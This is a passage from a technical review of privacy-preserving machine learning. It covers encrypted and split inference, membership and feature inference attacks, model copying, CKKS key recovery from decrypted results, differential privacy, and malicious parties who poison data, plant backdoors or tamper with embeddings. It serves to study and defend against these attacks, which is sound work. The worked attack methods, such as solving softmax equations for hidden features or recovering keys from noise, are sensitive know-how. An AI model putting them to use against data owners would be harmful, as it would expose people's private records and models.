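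Pereteanu and colleagues also tested membership inference. The attack was right 52.3% of the time when the attacker had 10% of the data and three shadow models. With 20% of the data and 20 shadow models, its accuracy rose to 59.6%. But they used standard attacks that don't exploit the readable middle layers, so a white-box attack might do better.

### Planning the split

Li and colleagues automate the choice of how to split a model across three machines. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, runs the first layers on unencrypted data and encrypts the resulting embedding. A nearby edge server runs the next layers on ciphertexts, and a more powerful cloud server finishes the prediction. Only the Pi has the secret key, so the two servers cannot decrypt anything even if they collude.

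Like the estimator in *CURE*, their planner adds up predicted times and picks the fastest allowed split. For VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, it put four of those layers on the Pi, one on the edge server and the rest in the cloud.

Inference on one image took 1,033 seconds: 800 in the cloud, 215 on the edge server, 17 for encryption and less than one for the Pi's layers. Li and colleagues estimate that encrypting the image immediately and running every layer in the cloud would take 13,357 seconds. Splitting increases traffic from 35 to 276 MB because the embeddings are larger than the image. The image has 150,528 numbers, while the embedding has 401,408 when it leaves the Pi and 802,816 when it leaves the edge server. The extra traffic added less than a second on the assumed fast connections.

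The 13-fold speed-up is doubtful because it is inconsistent with the planner's figures. The planner's estimate for the cloud is 40.45 seconds per billion calculations in convolutional layers. At that rate, the whole network would take about 1,250 seconds in the cloud, and splitting would make it only 1.2 times faster. The early layers may run slower than this because their embeddings are larger. But another plan has a similar problem. Its edge server runs two more convolutional layers, which leaves the cloud with less to do, yet the cloud's reported time rises from 800 to 1,247 seconds.

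It is also unclear how the ciphertexts remain usable throughout the network. The settings allow seven multiplications in a row, but the encrypted part has nine convolutional and three fully connected layers, which would need about 23 (one for each set of weights and one for each activation function). Li and colleagues do not mention bootstrapping.

The edge server seems to slow inference down. It takes 215 seconds to run a layer that the cloud could run in about 75, but the planner must assign it at least one layer. Without this rule, the total time would fall to around 890 seconds.

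The Pi ran 30% of the network's calculations in 0.66 seconds, so at the same speed it could run the whole network in just over two seconds. The planner doesn't allow this because the model's owner limits the Pi to 0.3% of the parameters. The customer's image would be just as private if it never left the Pi, so the other 17 minutes are needed only to keep the model secret from the customer.

### Encrypting only the last layer

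PRICE goes further and runs only a single linear layer in the cloud. A phone sends its image to a trusted edge server, for example one run by a hospital. The edge server computes the embedding unencrypted, then encrypts it and sends it to the cloud. It decrypts the class scores that the cloud returns.

The total time was 57 milliseconds for tasks with nine or ten classes and 185 milliseconds for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the ImageNet test, the edge server took 92 milliseconds, the network 19 and the cloud 74. Each image needed about 0.5 MB of traffic.

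PRICE is fast because it does so little computation under encryption. The cloud's ImageNet layer needs 768,000 multiplications, which the edge server could do faster than it can encrypt the embedding. Outsourcing the layer would make sense if its weights had to be kept secret from the edge server, but in the experiments the edge server had trained or fine-tuned most of the models itself. PRICE shows that one encrypted layer can be fast enough for interactive use, but not that outsourcing it is useful.

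### Encrypted language models

Google's open-source compiler HEIR makes it easier to encrypt whole networks by converting ordinary programs into ones that compute on encrypted data. In August 2026, Google published four pretrained models that HEIR can convert. Kun, one of HEIR's developers, describes the models as "small, but nontrivial".

Language models are much larger, and Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that encrypted ones were still far from practical deployment. An earlier system, *EncryptedLLM*, used graphics processors to run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on encrypted text. On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) that Bel-0 runs on eight Nvidia B200 processors, starts answering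 within five seconds and produces about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second. De Poorter says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed more exactly as 1.7 tokens per second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about a minute. Each token passes through 32 encrypted layers, all of which need bootstrapping. The prompt can have at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. Belfort suggests using Bel-0 to classify or summarise documents overnight, but for now the documents would have to be very short.

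Traffic is modest because the client and server don't exchange messages during the computation. A 100-token answer takes about 1.4 MB. But the server also needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for each secret key. Uploading them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take an hour, though each user would only have to do it once.

To avoid storing a separate set of keys for every user, Belfort gave all users of the public preview the same secret key and published the seed from which anyone can generate it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, including Belfort and its cloud provider. The preview does not match De Poorter's announcement, which says that only the user holds the key. On its demo page, Belfort invites visitors to "try a sensitive question" but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data. Some testers have used Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort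 plans to give every user or organisation its own key in future releases.

Bel-0 shows that a server can run a useful language model on encrypted text, but few people would need encrypted inference for this model. Llama's parameters are public and take about 16 GB at 16 bits each, so a user with a good workstation can run it privately without encryption. Encrypted inference will be more useful for models that are too large for the user's computer or that the provider won't release. Belfort plans to move to models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

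### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Encryption can also make predictions less accurate, but the encryption itself is rarely the main cause. A common cause is the polynomial that replaces an activation function. ReLU is equal to (x + |x|)/2, so only |x| needs approximating. Between −1 and 1, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error is 3/16 + 15x²/16. Stretching this to the range from −R to R gives

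ReLU(x) ≈ 3R/32 + x/2 + 15x²/(32R)

For R = 4, this is 0.375 + 0.5x + 0.117x². The table compares it with ReLU and with the version for R = 10.

| x | ReLU | Fitted from −4 to 4 | Fitted from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 7.09 | 0.63 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.09 | 10.63 |

The narrow version works reasonably well within its range but turns −10 into 7.09. In a deep network, the next layer would receive oversized numbers like this and might square them again. The wide version avoids this but is less accurate near zero, where many inputs may lie. A higher-degree polynomial would reduce both errors but use more levels.

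Li and colleagues instead train the network from the start with a different activation function, (αz)² + z, where α is learned. This function doesn't resemble ReLU (with α = 0.5, it turns −2 into −1 and 2 into 3), but the weights can adapt to it, and it needs only one multiplication of ciphertexts.

### Separating the causes of accuracy loss

Comparing networks before and after a single change shows where the accuracy goes.

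| Change | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the last layer (PRICE) | ImageNet | 85.99% | 85.99% |
| Encrypting the later layers (Li and colleagues) | Tissue images | 91.44% | 91.43% |
| Replacing ReLU and the pooling method (Li and colleagues) | Tissue images | 94.62% | 91.44% |
| Replacing ReLU and the pooling method (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 93.40% | 88.53% |
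| Restricting attention to one bank's transactions (Fenaux and colleagues) | Card fraud | 86.88% | 74.17% |

The first two rows show that limited precision has almost no effect. In PRICE, the largest relative error in any class score was about 0.03%, too small to change a prediction. The evidence from Li and colleagues is weaker because they probably didn't do all their accuracy runs under encryption. Their figures come from ten runs of 1,000 images, which would take about four months per dataset at 1,033 seconds an image.

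Precision may matter more in training, where errors can build up over many updates. This buildup may account for part of the 2.65-point accuracy loss in *Split Ways*.

Replacing parts of the network has a larger effect. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.87 points when Li and colleagues changed both ReLU and the pooling method, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. They pooled by averaging neighbouring values because CKKS cannot easily find the largest of several numbers. Split HE avoids some of these compromises because the client runs the middle layers normally. It reached 90.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.6% for earlier encrypted systems, which used a smaller network.

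The largest loss in the table comes from dividing the network among the banks. When the whole network runs under MPC, attention can compare any two of a customer's transactions. In the split versions, each bank's bottom model receives only that bank's transactions, and the top model has no attention layers. The split versions may therefore miss a suspicious pattern that involves cards from different banks, such as purchases in two distant cities within an hour.

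The 86.88% figure must come from running the full network without MPC, since testing the whole dataset under MPC would have taken 157 days. It therefore excludes any errors from approximating softmax, although these are unlikely to explain much of the 12.71-point gap.

The hybrid reached 76.67%, 2.5 points better than running the entire top model under MPC. Fenaux and colleagues think the discriminator helped by forcing the bottom models to discard irrelevant detail. But the dataset has only 1,000 customers and the two methods used different training settings, so the difference may be chance. The hybrid's advantage is harder to dismiss on a second task, predicting sales at German shops, where its typical error was 41% lower.

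Fenaux and colleagues suggest recovering the lost accuracy by adding attention layers to the public head, where they would run at normal speed. These layers could compare transactions from different banks, but only using the information in the public embeddings. If the banks put more useful detail into those embeddings, an attacker would have more to reconstruct.

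## What decrypted results still reveal

Even if a protocol hides every embedding, gradient and parameter, someone still receives the prediction, and the protocol's security proof does not limit what that prediction reveals. Perfect secrecy during the computation therefore reduces a white-box attacker to a black-box one, but it does not prevent black-box attacks. For example, the membership inference attacks by Nasr and colleagues that used only the final output would work just as well against an encrypted network.

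### Membership from confidence scores

A network's loss is usually lower on its training records than on other records, so an attacker can use a loss threshold to guess whether a record was in the training data. To set the threshold, the attacker submits records known not to be in the training data and notes the loss on each. If 10% of them have a loss below 0.05, which means a score above 95% for the correct label, the attacker can classify every record with a loss below 0.05 as a training record and expect to misclassify about 10% of the records that weren't used in training.

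Jin and colleagues ran a refined version of this attack in 2026 on a CIFAR-10 network trained by two parties. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That leak is modest on average, but it can be larger for people who stand out, such as the only patient with a rare disease.

The parties in vertical learning already know who was in the training data, so the attackers who try to infer this are outsiders who can query the finished model. In horizontal learning, the other clients also have a reason to try.

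### Features from predictions

The label holder in vertical learning sees a prediction for every new customer and can use it to infer what the feature parties know about that customer. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that knows a customer's age and income, and a fintech company that knows the customer's deposit and how often they shop online. The paper assumes that a secure protocol reveals only the class scores. The bank also has the trained model's parameters, which it may need to explain its decisions.

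In a logistic model with several classes, each class k has a weighted sum of the features, zₖ, and softmax turns these sums into scores vₖ. The bank cannot recover zₖ from vₖ alone, but the softmax denominator is the same for every class and cancels out:

ln v₁ − ln v₂ = z₁ − z₂

This is a linear equation in the unknown features. With c classes, the bank gets c − 1 such equations, so it can solve for up to c − 1 unknown features exactly.

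In Luo and colleagues' example, a customer aged 25 with an income of 2,000 gets the scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After the bank fills in everything it knows, two equations remain for the deposit d and the shopping frequency s:

0.0003d + 0.01s = 2.434
−0.0002d + 0.03s = −1.511

The solution is d = 8,012 and s = 3.05, while the true values are 8,000 and 3. The small error comes from rounding the scores to three decimals. With two decimals, the bank would get 8,218 and 2.1. With one decimal, the third score rounds to 0, which has no logarithm, and the attack fails. On a real dataset with 11 classes, the attack recovered ten unknown features without error.

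Luo and colleagues attack neural networks, which do not give linear equations, by training a generator. It takes the bank's own features and random numbers, and outputs a guess at the other party's features. The bank runs the guess through the joint model, compares the resulting scores with the real ones, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. Over many customers, the generator learns how the two parties' features are related. Rounding the scores hardly affects this attack.

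On bank marketing data with 40% of the features hidden, the generator's mean squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guesses (all features ran from 0 to 1). Always guessing 0.5 is a stronger baseline because it avoids the error added by the guesses' own randomness. It would have had an error between 0.16 and 0.18.

In *PRIVEE*, Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) repeated the generator attack on five datasets and described the recovery as nearly perfect, but their errors vary too much between datasets to support that description. At the middle of three attack strengths, the error was 0.012 on CIFAR-100, 0.103 on handwritten digits, 0.124 on CIFAR-10 and 0.232 on census records. If these features also run from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25, so the attack recovered little about the people in the census.

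Their defence multiplies each score by a random factor that preserves the order of the classes. The attack's error then rises as high as 20, but this overstates the protection, since an attacker can discard impossible values. The factors are also easy to guess. With ten classes and one test's settings, the factor for the highest score always lies between 5.32 and 5.80. Anyone who knows the settings can divide the scaled score by 5.56 to recover the original to within about 4%, apart from a constant shift that is also public.

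Hiding the trained model is a better defence because both of Luo and colleagues' attacks need its parameters, but other attacks remain possible. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attacker who uses auxiliary data to train a substitute for the feature party's model and then attacks the substitute. A bank that knows the missing features of some customers could also train a network to predict those features directly from its own features and the scores.

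### Copying the model

A customer can also use predictions to copy the model. For example, suppose a hidden logistic model has two features, and the customer submits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back the probabilities 0.269, 0.731 and 0.5. Applying ln(p/(1 − p)) undoes the logistic function and gives −1, 1 and 0. The constant term is therefore −1, the first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the second is 0 − (−1) = 1.

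Copying a deep network takes many more queries, and the customer usually gets an approximate copy by training a new network on the answers. Even an approximate copy can restore some of the white-box access that encryption removed. Encryption also makes copying harder to detect, because a server that cannot read the queries can count them but cannot check whether they look like real customers' queries.

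A label holder in vertical learning can choose only its own features, but this is enough to defeat part of BlindFL's protection. It can submit the same customer several times with different made-up values for those features and work out its own weights from the changes in Z. It can then subtract its own contribution from Z to get the feature party's exact contribution.

### Returning a label, or releasing the model

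Returning only the predicted label removes the equations that Luo and colleagues solve, but the label can still reveal private information. In their decision tree example, the bank uses its own features to narrow five possible paths through the tree to two. The predicted label then rules out one of these, and the remaining path shows that the customer's deposit is above 5,000.

Predicted labels also reveal membership in the training data if the network is more accurate on that data than on new records. Suppose it correctly classifies 99% of training records and 75% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that only the correctly classified records were used in training is correct for 99% of training records and 25% of new ones, or 62% overall when there are equally many of each.

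The customer can still copy the model, but needs more queries. In the two-feature model above, the label changes at 0.5 along the first axis and at 1 along the second. The customer can find both points by repeatedly halving the interval, and they determine the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. The copy makes the same decisions as the original, although its probabilities may differ.

Releasing the trained model in the clear gives every recipient white-box access to its parameters and lets them run unlimited queries unnoticed. This makes the gradient-based membership attack possible again, however well the parties protected the training. Liu and colleagues rank protocols that hide the whole training process but release the models one level below the strictest, and model completion still works against them.

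### How CKKS results can expose the key

Trivedi and colleagues describe an attack by Li and Micciancio that recovers the secret key of CKKS when parties share decrypted results.

The attack uses the noise that remains in the decrypted result, c₀ + c₁·s. With ordinary numbers in place of polynomials, let the key s be 4, and store the message 24 as 24,000 with a noise of 3. If c₁ is 150, then c₀ is 24,003 − 600 = 23,403. Someone who has the ciphertext and sees the result, 24.003, can compute

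(24,003 − 23,403) / 150 = 4

and has the key. An exact scheme such as BFV rounds the noise away and returns 24. In real ciphertexts, where the division is modulo q, leaving out even this small noise gives a completely different answer.

This attack is possible when whoever holds the ciphertext also sees the decrypted result, so a client that keeps its decrypted predictions to itself is safe from it. The revised protocol in *Split Without a Leak* meets this condition because the client returns decrypted weights to the server. Unless the client first rounds the weights or adds noise to them, the server may be able to work out the key and decrypt every embedding.

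The usual security definition for encryption, IND-CPA, misses this problem. It requires that an attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one cannot tell which it is, but the attacker never sees a decrypted result. The stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, adds decryption:

1. The attacker submits pairs of messages. A challenger encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair.
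2. The attacker chooses computations to run on the ciphertexts.
3. The attacker may see a decrypted result if the exact answer would be the same for the left and right messages.
4. The attacker guesses whether the challenger encrypted the left or the right messages.

The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess the choice noticeably better than chance. Because of the condition in step 3, the correct answer cannot reveal the choice, so only the noise could.

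The standard remedy is noise flooding. The party decrypting a result adds fresh random noise, much larger than the noise that depends on the key, before anyone sees the result. OpenFHE, the library that Trivedi and colleagues use, does this, which reduces precision somewhat.

Flooding fails if the added noise is too small. Adding 100 ciphertexts with independent errors makes the typical error 10 times larger, but adding 100 copies of the same ciphertext makes it 100 times larger. A library that always treats errors as independent would add only a tenth of the noise needed in the second case. Later attacks recovered keys by exploiting such average-case estimates, so a safe design needs worst-case estimates. It must also limit how often it decrypts the same ciphertext, because an attacker can average out the flooding noise over repeated decryptions.

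### Differential privacy

Noise flooding protects the key, while differential privacy protects the people in the training data. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every set V of possible outputs,

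P(M(D) ∈ V) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ V) + δ

In (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a smaller ε means the output can depend less on any one person, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone was in the data, the output can raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ = 0. This bound is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8, so a large ε guarantees very little, even if known attacks perform poorly.

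An example shows why flooding does not provide this guarantee. Suppose a decrypted sum is 24 with one patient's record and 23 without it. If the CKKS noise is at most 0.00001, flooding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hides it well, but the two sums are still 100 standard deviations apart. For ε below 1, the usual formula for Gaussian noise is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the most that one person can change the result. With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 9.7, almost a thousand times the flooding noise. Trivedi and colleagues use flooding instead of noise calibrated to a privacy budget and argue that it obscures individual contributions. Without a limit on those contributions and enough noise to cover them, SplitML has no such budget for its training data.

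Each release uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the simplest rule, the ε values add up, so 100 noisy predictions with ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 10. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore prefer to add noise once, to the model itself. Anything computed from a differentially private model has the same guarantee, so customers can query it as often as they like.

The guarantee does not cover the person whose record a customer submits. Luo and colleagues point out that hiding this record the same way would require the model to give nearly the same prediction for every input, which would make it useless. When Madabushi and colleagues added noise to the scores with ε = 0.5, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 64 percentage points.

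### Adding noise during encrypted training

Jin and colleagues combine MPC with differential privacy for vertical learning. Each feature party runs a pretrained bottom model, which stays fixed, and splits its embeddings into shares for three servers. The label holder does the same with its labels. The protocol is secure if all the servers are semi-honest and none of them collude. Training the top model, a single layer, then goes as follows:

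1. The servers secretly shuffle the records, because the parties all know the original order and could otherwise tell who was in each batch.
2. They compute each record's gradient on shares and scale down any that is longer than a set limit.
3. They add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise that they have generated as shares, and update the model.

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the data, depending on which images the bottom models had been pretrained on.

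| Pretraining | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.01% | 69.38% | 73.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.42% | 81.19% | 81.69% |

The noise probably accounts for only part of the loss. In the second row, accuracy rises by just half a point when ε goes from 1 to 10, even though the noise becomes much weaker. The network without privacy also had an advantage because its bottom models kept training. A variant of the protocol also updates the bottom models with noisy gradients, but this added less than one point at ε = 10 and took about nine times as long per batch with ImageNet pretraining.

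With MPC, the parties need much less noise because the servers add it only to the summed gradients. If each party adds noise to its own embeddings before sending them, accuracy after 100 passes is 10% at ε = 1, no better than guessing, and 28% at ε = 10. The shuffled protocol reached 64% and 74% at the same ε values. It took 14.9 seconds and 474 MB of traffic to process a batch of 128 images on a local network, so 20 passes would take more than a day.

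At ε = 8, the membership attack's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.52 or below, which is close to random guessing. Freezing the bottom models may account for some of this drop, since a single trained layer can memorise less than a whole network.

Yıldırım and colleagues propose a similar combination for horizontal learning. The clients train under CKKS with a key divided among them, as in POSEIDON. When they want to inspect the model, the server adds noise to an encrypted copy, and the clients decrypt only that copy. Training continues from the version without the added noise, so errors do not build up from round to round.

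The experiment compared encrypted training with training in which every client adds noise to its update in every round. The task was to recognise 62 different handwritten characters. Each of the 100 clients was one writer, and five clients took part in each of the 500 rounds. The figures for encrypted training are for a single release at the end.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Method | Test loss | Estimated ε |
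|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Noise in every round | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted training | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Noise in every round | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted training | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Encrypted training did better on both measures. Colluding clients can isolate one client's noisy update in the ordinary method, but with encrypted training they see only a noisy average of five updates. Inspecting the model in every round raised the estimated ε to 8.43 at the lower noise level, still below 9.13.

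Yıldırım and colleagues report loss instead of accuracy. A loss of 1.09 means that the network typically gave the right character a probability of about 34%, compared with 9% for a loss of 2.37. Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.07 increased the loss of encrypted training from 0.86 to 1.09, which is the clearest measure of how much the extra privacy worsened the network's predictions.

The ε values are estimated from how well one membership attack worked, so a stronger attack could raise them. They are not a proven guarantee like the one in Jin and colleagues' protocol, which limits the size of every record's gradient. The algorithms Yıldırım and colleagues tested set no such limit, so one client with unusual data could change the model by more than the noise can hide. The estimates also required 4,000 training runs, too many to carry out under encryption, so the researchers ran them unencrypted.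 They checked separately, by simulating CKKS noise and polynomial activation functions, that encryption would barely change the final loss.

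## Dishonest parties, collusion and control of the keys

The security proofs for most of the protocols described so far cover only semi-honest parties, so the guarantee ends as soon as a party alters a message. Homomorphic encryption makes this easy because anyone with the public key can encrypt a number of their choice or add it to an existing ciphertext, and the key holder will decrypt the result without noticing. The digital signatures in *A More Secure Split* confirm who sent a ciphertext, but not that the sender computed it correctly.

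### A server that returns wrong results

Feature-space hijacking needs readable embeddings to train its discriminator, so encryption stops the original attack. But a malicious server can still steer the client's model, because CKKS lets it compute on embeddings it cannot read. Suppose the server in a U-shaped protocol returns the embedding's gradient as a ciphertext. The embedding is (2, −1), and the server wants to move it to (5, 0). It subtracts (5, 0) from the encrypted embedding and returns the result as the gradient. The client decrypts (−3, −1) and updates its bottom model, which moves the embedding towards (5, 0). If the server does this for every record, all the embeddings move towards one point, which ruins the network.

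In principle, the server could also train the discriminator under encryption and make the client's bottom model imitate the server's pilot network. The server would still have only encrypted embeddings, so its decoder could not produce a readable image. The attack would succeed later if the client encrypted its embeddings during training but not when using the finished model.

One malicious server has less control when two servers hold additive shares. It can add an error to the gradient by changing its own share, but it cannot set the gradient to a value that depends on the embedding.

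The client's reaction can leak information too. A server could compute a result that becomes enormous only for abnormal heartbeats. If the client then stops or asks for the result again, the server learns something about the heartbeat.

BlindFL's proof also assumes semi-honest parties, and a malicious label holder can learn about party A's features by sending false gradients. In the earlier example, A's weights were (3, −1), and its features were (1, 2) for one person and (2, 2) for another. Suppose the label holder sends an encrypted gradient of 1 for the first person and 0 for everyone else. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's weights become (2.9, −1.2). If the label holder keeps its own weights unchanged, the second person's Z falls by 0.6. Dividing by 0.1 gives 6, which is the dot product of the two people's features, 1 × 2 + 2 × 2. The label holder can repeat this for any pair of people.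 If it already knows A's features for enough people, it can solve for everyone else's.

When a customer only wants predictions, a malicious server can save money by running a worse model. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, points out that earlier work on malicious servers did not check the model's accuracy. A customer can check it by mixing in records whose correct answers are known, since the server cannot tell which encrypted records are tests. This catches a model that is generally poor, but it can miss a single false answer. If 10 of 100 records are tests, a server that falsifies one answer at random has a 90% chance of avoiding the tests.

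### Poisoned updates that nobody can inspect

A malicious client can poison the model by training on false records or by sending false parameters. Suppose ten hospitals contribute equally to the average of one weight. Nine send 0.50, and the tenth wants the average to be 0.80, so it sends 10 × 0.80 − 9 × 0.50 = 3.50. A server that could read the individual updates would notice the 3.50 alongside nine values of 0.50. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the total, 8.0, which it would also get if every hospital had sent 0.80.

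Defences such as Krum compare the clients' updates and discard the outliers, so they need either readable updates or a way to compare encrypted ones. They are also hard to use in split learning, where clients take turns, so the server has no simultaneous updates to compare.

Khan and Michalas describe two ways to poison the training data in split learning. A client can attach wrong labels, or keep the labels correct and subtly alter the inputs. The server has difficulty detecting either because it never sees the raw records. A client can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. This is easier in the U-shaped arrangement because the client controls both the inputs and the labels. Servers can plant backdoors too. In one attack, the server builds the trigger into its own layers after training, without altering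 any gradients or training data.

### VeFIT

A feature party can behave honestly throughout training and start cheating once the model is in use. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a bank that pays another company for embeddings to help detect card fraud. Their attack, VeFIT, works as follows:

1. The feature party infers some training labels from the gradients it received and trains a substitute for the label holder's top model. In the experiments, it had 10% of the labels.
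2. It finds one fixed change to its inputs and another to its bottom model that together make the substitute give wrong answers.
3. It applies the same changes to any record it wants to tamper with, which takes almost no extra time.

If h is the honest embedding and ĥ the altered one, the second step minimises

λ₁ · ‖ĥ − h‖ − λ₂ · log(1 − p(y | ĥ))

where p(y | ĥ) is the probability that the substitute gives to the correct label y, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the altered embedding close to the honest one. The second is small when the correct label looks unlikely.

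The table gives the results when the party tampered with every record. The success rate appears to be the share of predictions that changed.

| Data | Honest accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% | 28.92% |
| Credit card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% | 51.36% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% | 36.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% | 36.82% |

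Accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also tested three existing detectors on data in which half the embeddings were altered. On average, the detectors found only 29% of the altered embeddings, and about 53% of those they flagged were altered, little better than chance. These detectors need to read the embeddings, so if encryption hides the embeddings from everyone else, the attacker no longer needs to keep the altered ones close to the honest ones, which makes the attack easier.

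Huang and colleagues propose an audit called VeFIA. A hardware enclave on the feature party's computer runs the first layers of the bottom model on a secret random sample of records, and an outside coordinator runs the remaining layers. The label holder compares these results with the embeddings it received. The enclave also stores hashes (short fingerprints) of the party's original data and trained model to detect later changes.

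If the audit checks m records and the party tampers with a fraction K of a large set, the chance of catching at least one altered embedding is about 1 − (1 − K)ᵐ. Enclaves are slow, so Huang and colleagues check only as many records as the enclave and coordinator can process while the feature party does its normal work. They report an overhead of 0.56%.

| Data | Records checked | Tampering needed for 99.99% detection (formula) | Same threshold as measured |
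|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Credit card fraud | 39.6% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Medical images | 0.42% | 11.69% | 10.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35% | 16.15% | 11.21% |

The paper's main claim is that the audit has a 99.99% chance of catching the attacker once tampering exceeds 5.4%. The 5.4% threshold is the average of the last column, so it does not apply to either image dataset. The measured thresholds also look too low. For CIFAR-10, the audit checks about 52 of 15,000 records, which gives it about a 99.8% chance of catching tampering at the measured threshold of 11.21%, below the claimed 99.99%. The exact formula gives an average threshold of 7.0%.

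The audit is much weaker against targeted fraud. A feature party that tampers with 1% of the CIFAR-10 records has about a 41% chance of being caught. If it alters only one record, the chance is 0.35%. If the wearable maker wanted one ineligible applicant approved, an audit with so few checks would therefore be very unlikely to catch it.

VeFIA also requires the parties to trust the enclave, and the coordinator must not collude with anyone. The coordinator sees embeddings from the first layers. Huang and colleagues alter these embeddings to make reconstruction harder, which lowers accuracy by an average of 0.51%. The enclave takes the data hashes before training. In live fraud detection, the data about a new transaction do not exist at that point, so the hashes cannot show whether the feature party changed them.

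*PVF-FD* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) addresses a simpler fraud, in which a feature party sends worthless embeddings to collect its payment. An extra task during training brings honest parties' embeddings closer to the label holder's information than a dishonest party's embeddings are. The parties can measure this distance under encryption. VeFIT would probably escape this test because its feature party trains honestly and later keeps its embeddings close to the honest ones.

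### Extracting a model through altered shares

A malicious client may want to copy the server's model. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl et al., 2021) showed that many secure inference protocols designed for semi-honest clients make this easier. Its attack recovers the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack, and works on much deeper networks.

The attack works on protocols in which the client and server hold additive shares of the values between layers. For example, the last layer might have weights (3, 4) and a constant of 1. The client subtracts a large number from its shares of both inputs to the preceding ReLU, so ReLU outputs two zeros and the client receives the constant, 1. It then repeats the query and adds 1 to its share of the first ReLU output. The last layer now receives (1, 0) and outputs 4, so the first weight is 3. A third query reveals the second weight.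 The number of earlier layers doesn't matter, because the client overrides their outputs. Once it knows the last layer, the client can apply the same method to the layer before, using ReLU to set all but one of that layer's outputs to zero.

This attack doesn't work when the server runs the whole network under homomorphic encryption, because the customer encrypts an input, receives only the final result and has no shares to alter.

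Lehmkuhl and colleagues designed the Muse protocol to resist malicious clients while assuming that the server is semi-honest. These assumptions suit a company with a reputation to protect and many anonymous customers. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues later designed SIMC for the same situation. Dong and colleagues address the opposite case, a malicious server.

### How many parties have to collude

The table shows who could read one party's private values by pooling what they know, even if everyone follows the protocol.

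| Protection | Who can read the values |
|---|---|
| Additive shares on two servers | Both servers together |
| CKKS key divided among N parties | Nobody, unless all N parties contribute |
| Shamir shares or threshold decryption | Any t parties, where t is the threshold |
| Secure aggregation | The server with all the other clients, or with enough clients to rebuild the masks |
| One secret key shared by all clients | Any one client that obtains the ciphertext |
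| Keys created by a central authority | The authority alone, if it keeps a copy and obtains the ciphertext |

If the clients share a key, the server can break the protection by colluding with just one of them, or on its own if the key is public, as in the Bel-0 preview.

A lower threshold makes the system more reliable but less private. If ten hospitals are each online 95% of the time, all ten are available only 60% of the time, while at least six are available more than 99.99% of the time. But with a threshold of six, any six hospitals can together read the updates of the other four. A server that can register fake clients can create its own colluders, so the threshold protects privacy only if someone checks who joins.

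Dividing the key does not ensure that the parties decrypt the right ciphertext. A malicious server could send them one hospital's encrypted update and call it the sum of all the updates. The hospitals could prevent this by downloading every encrypted update and adding them up themselves, but this would create much more traffic. To check the output of a deep network, they would have to repeat the whole encrypted computation or require the server to prove that it did the computation correctly.

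A malicious party can also change the decrypted result. In the earlier CKKS example, three clients contributed 300, −150 and 450 to decrypt the number 24. If the third sends 455 instead, the result becomes 29, and the others cannot tell who changed it.

### Checking computations without reading them

Authenticated shares let parties detect altered values. The parties hold shares of each value z and of a tag αz, where α is a secret number that none of them knows. For example, if z = 2 and α = 11, the tag is 22 modulo 97.

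| | First server | Second server | Sum modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value z | 50 | 49 | 2 |
| Secret α | 40 | 68 | 11 |
| Tag αz | 70 | 49 | 22 |

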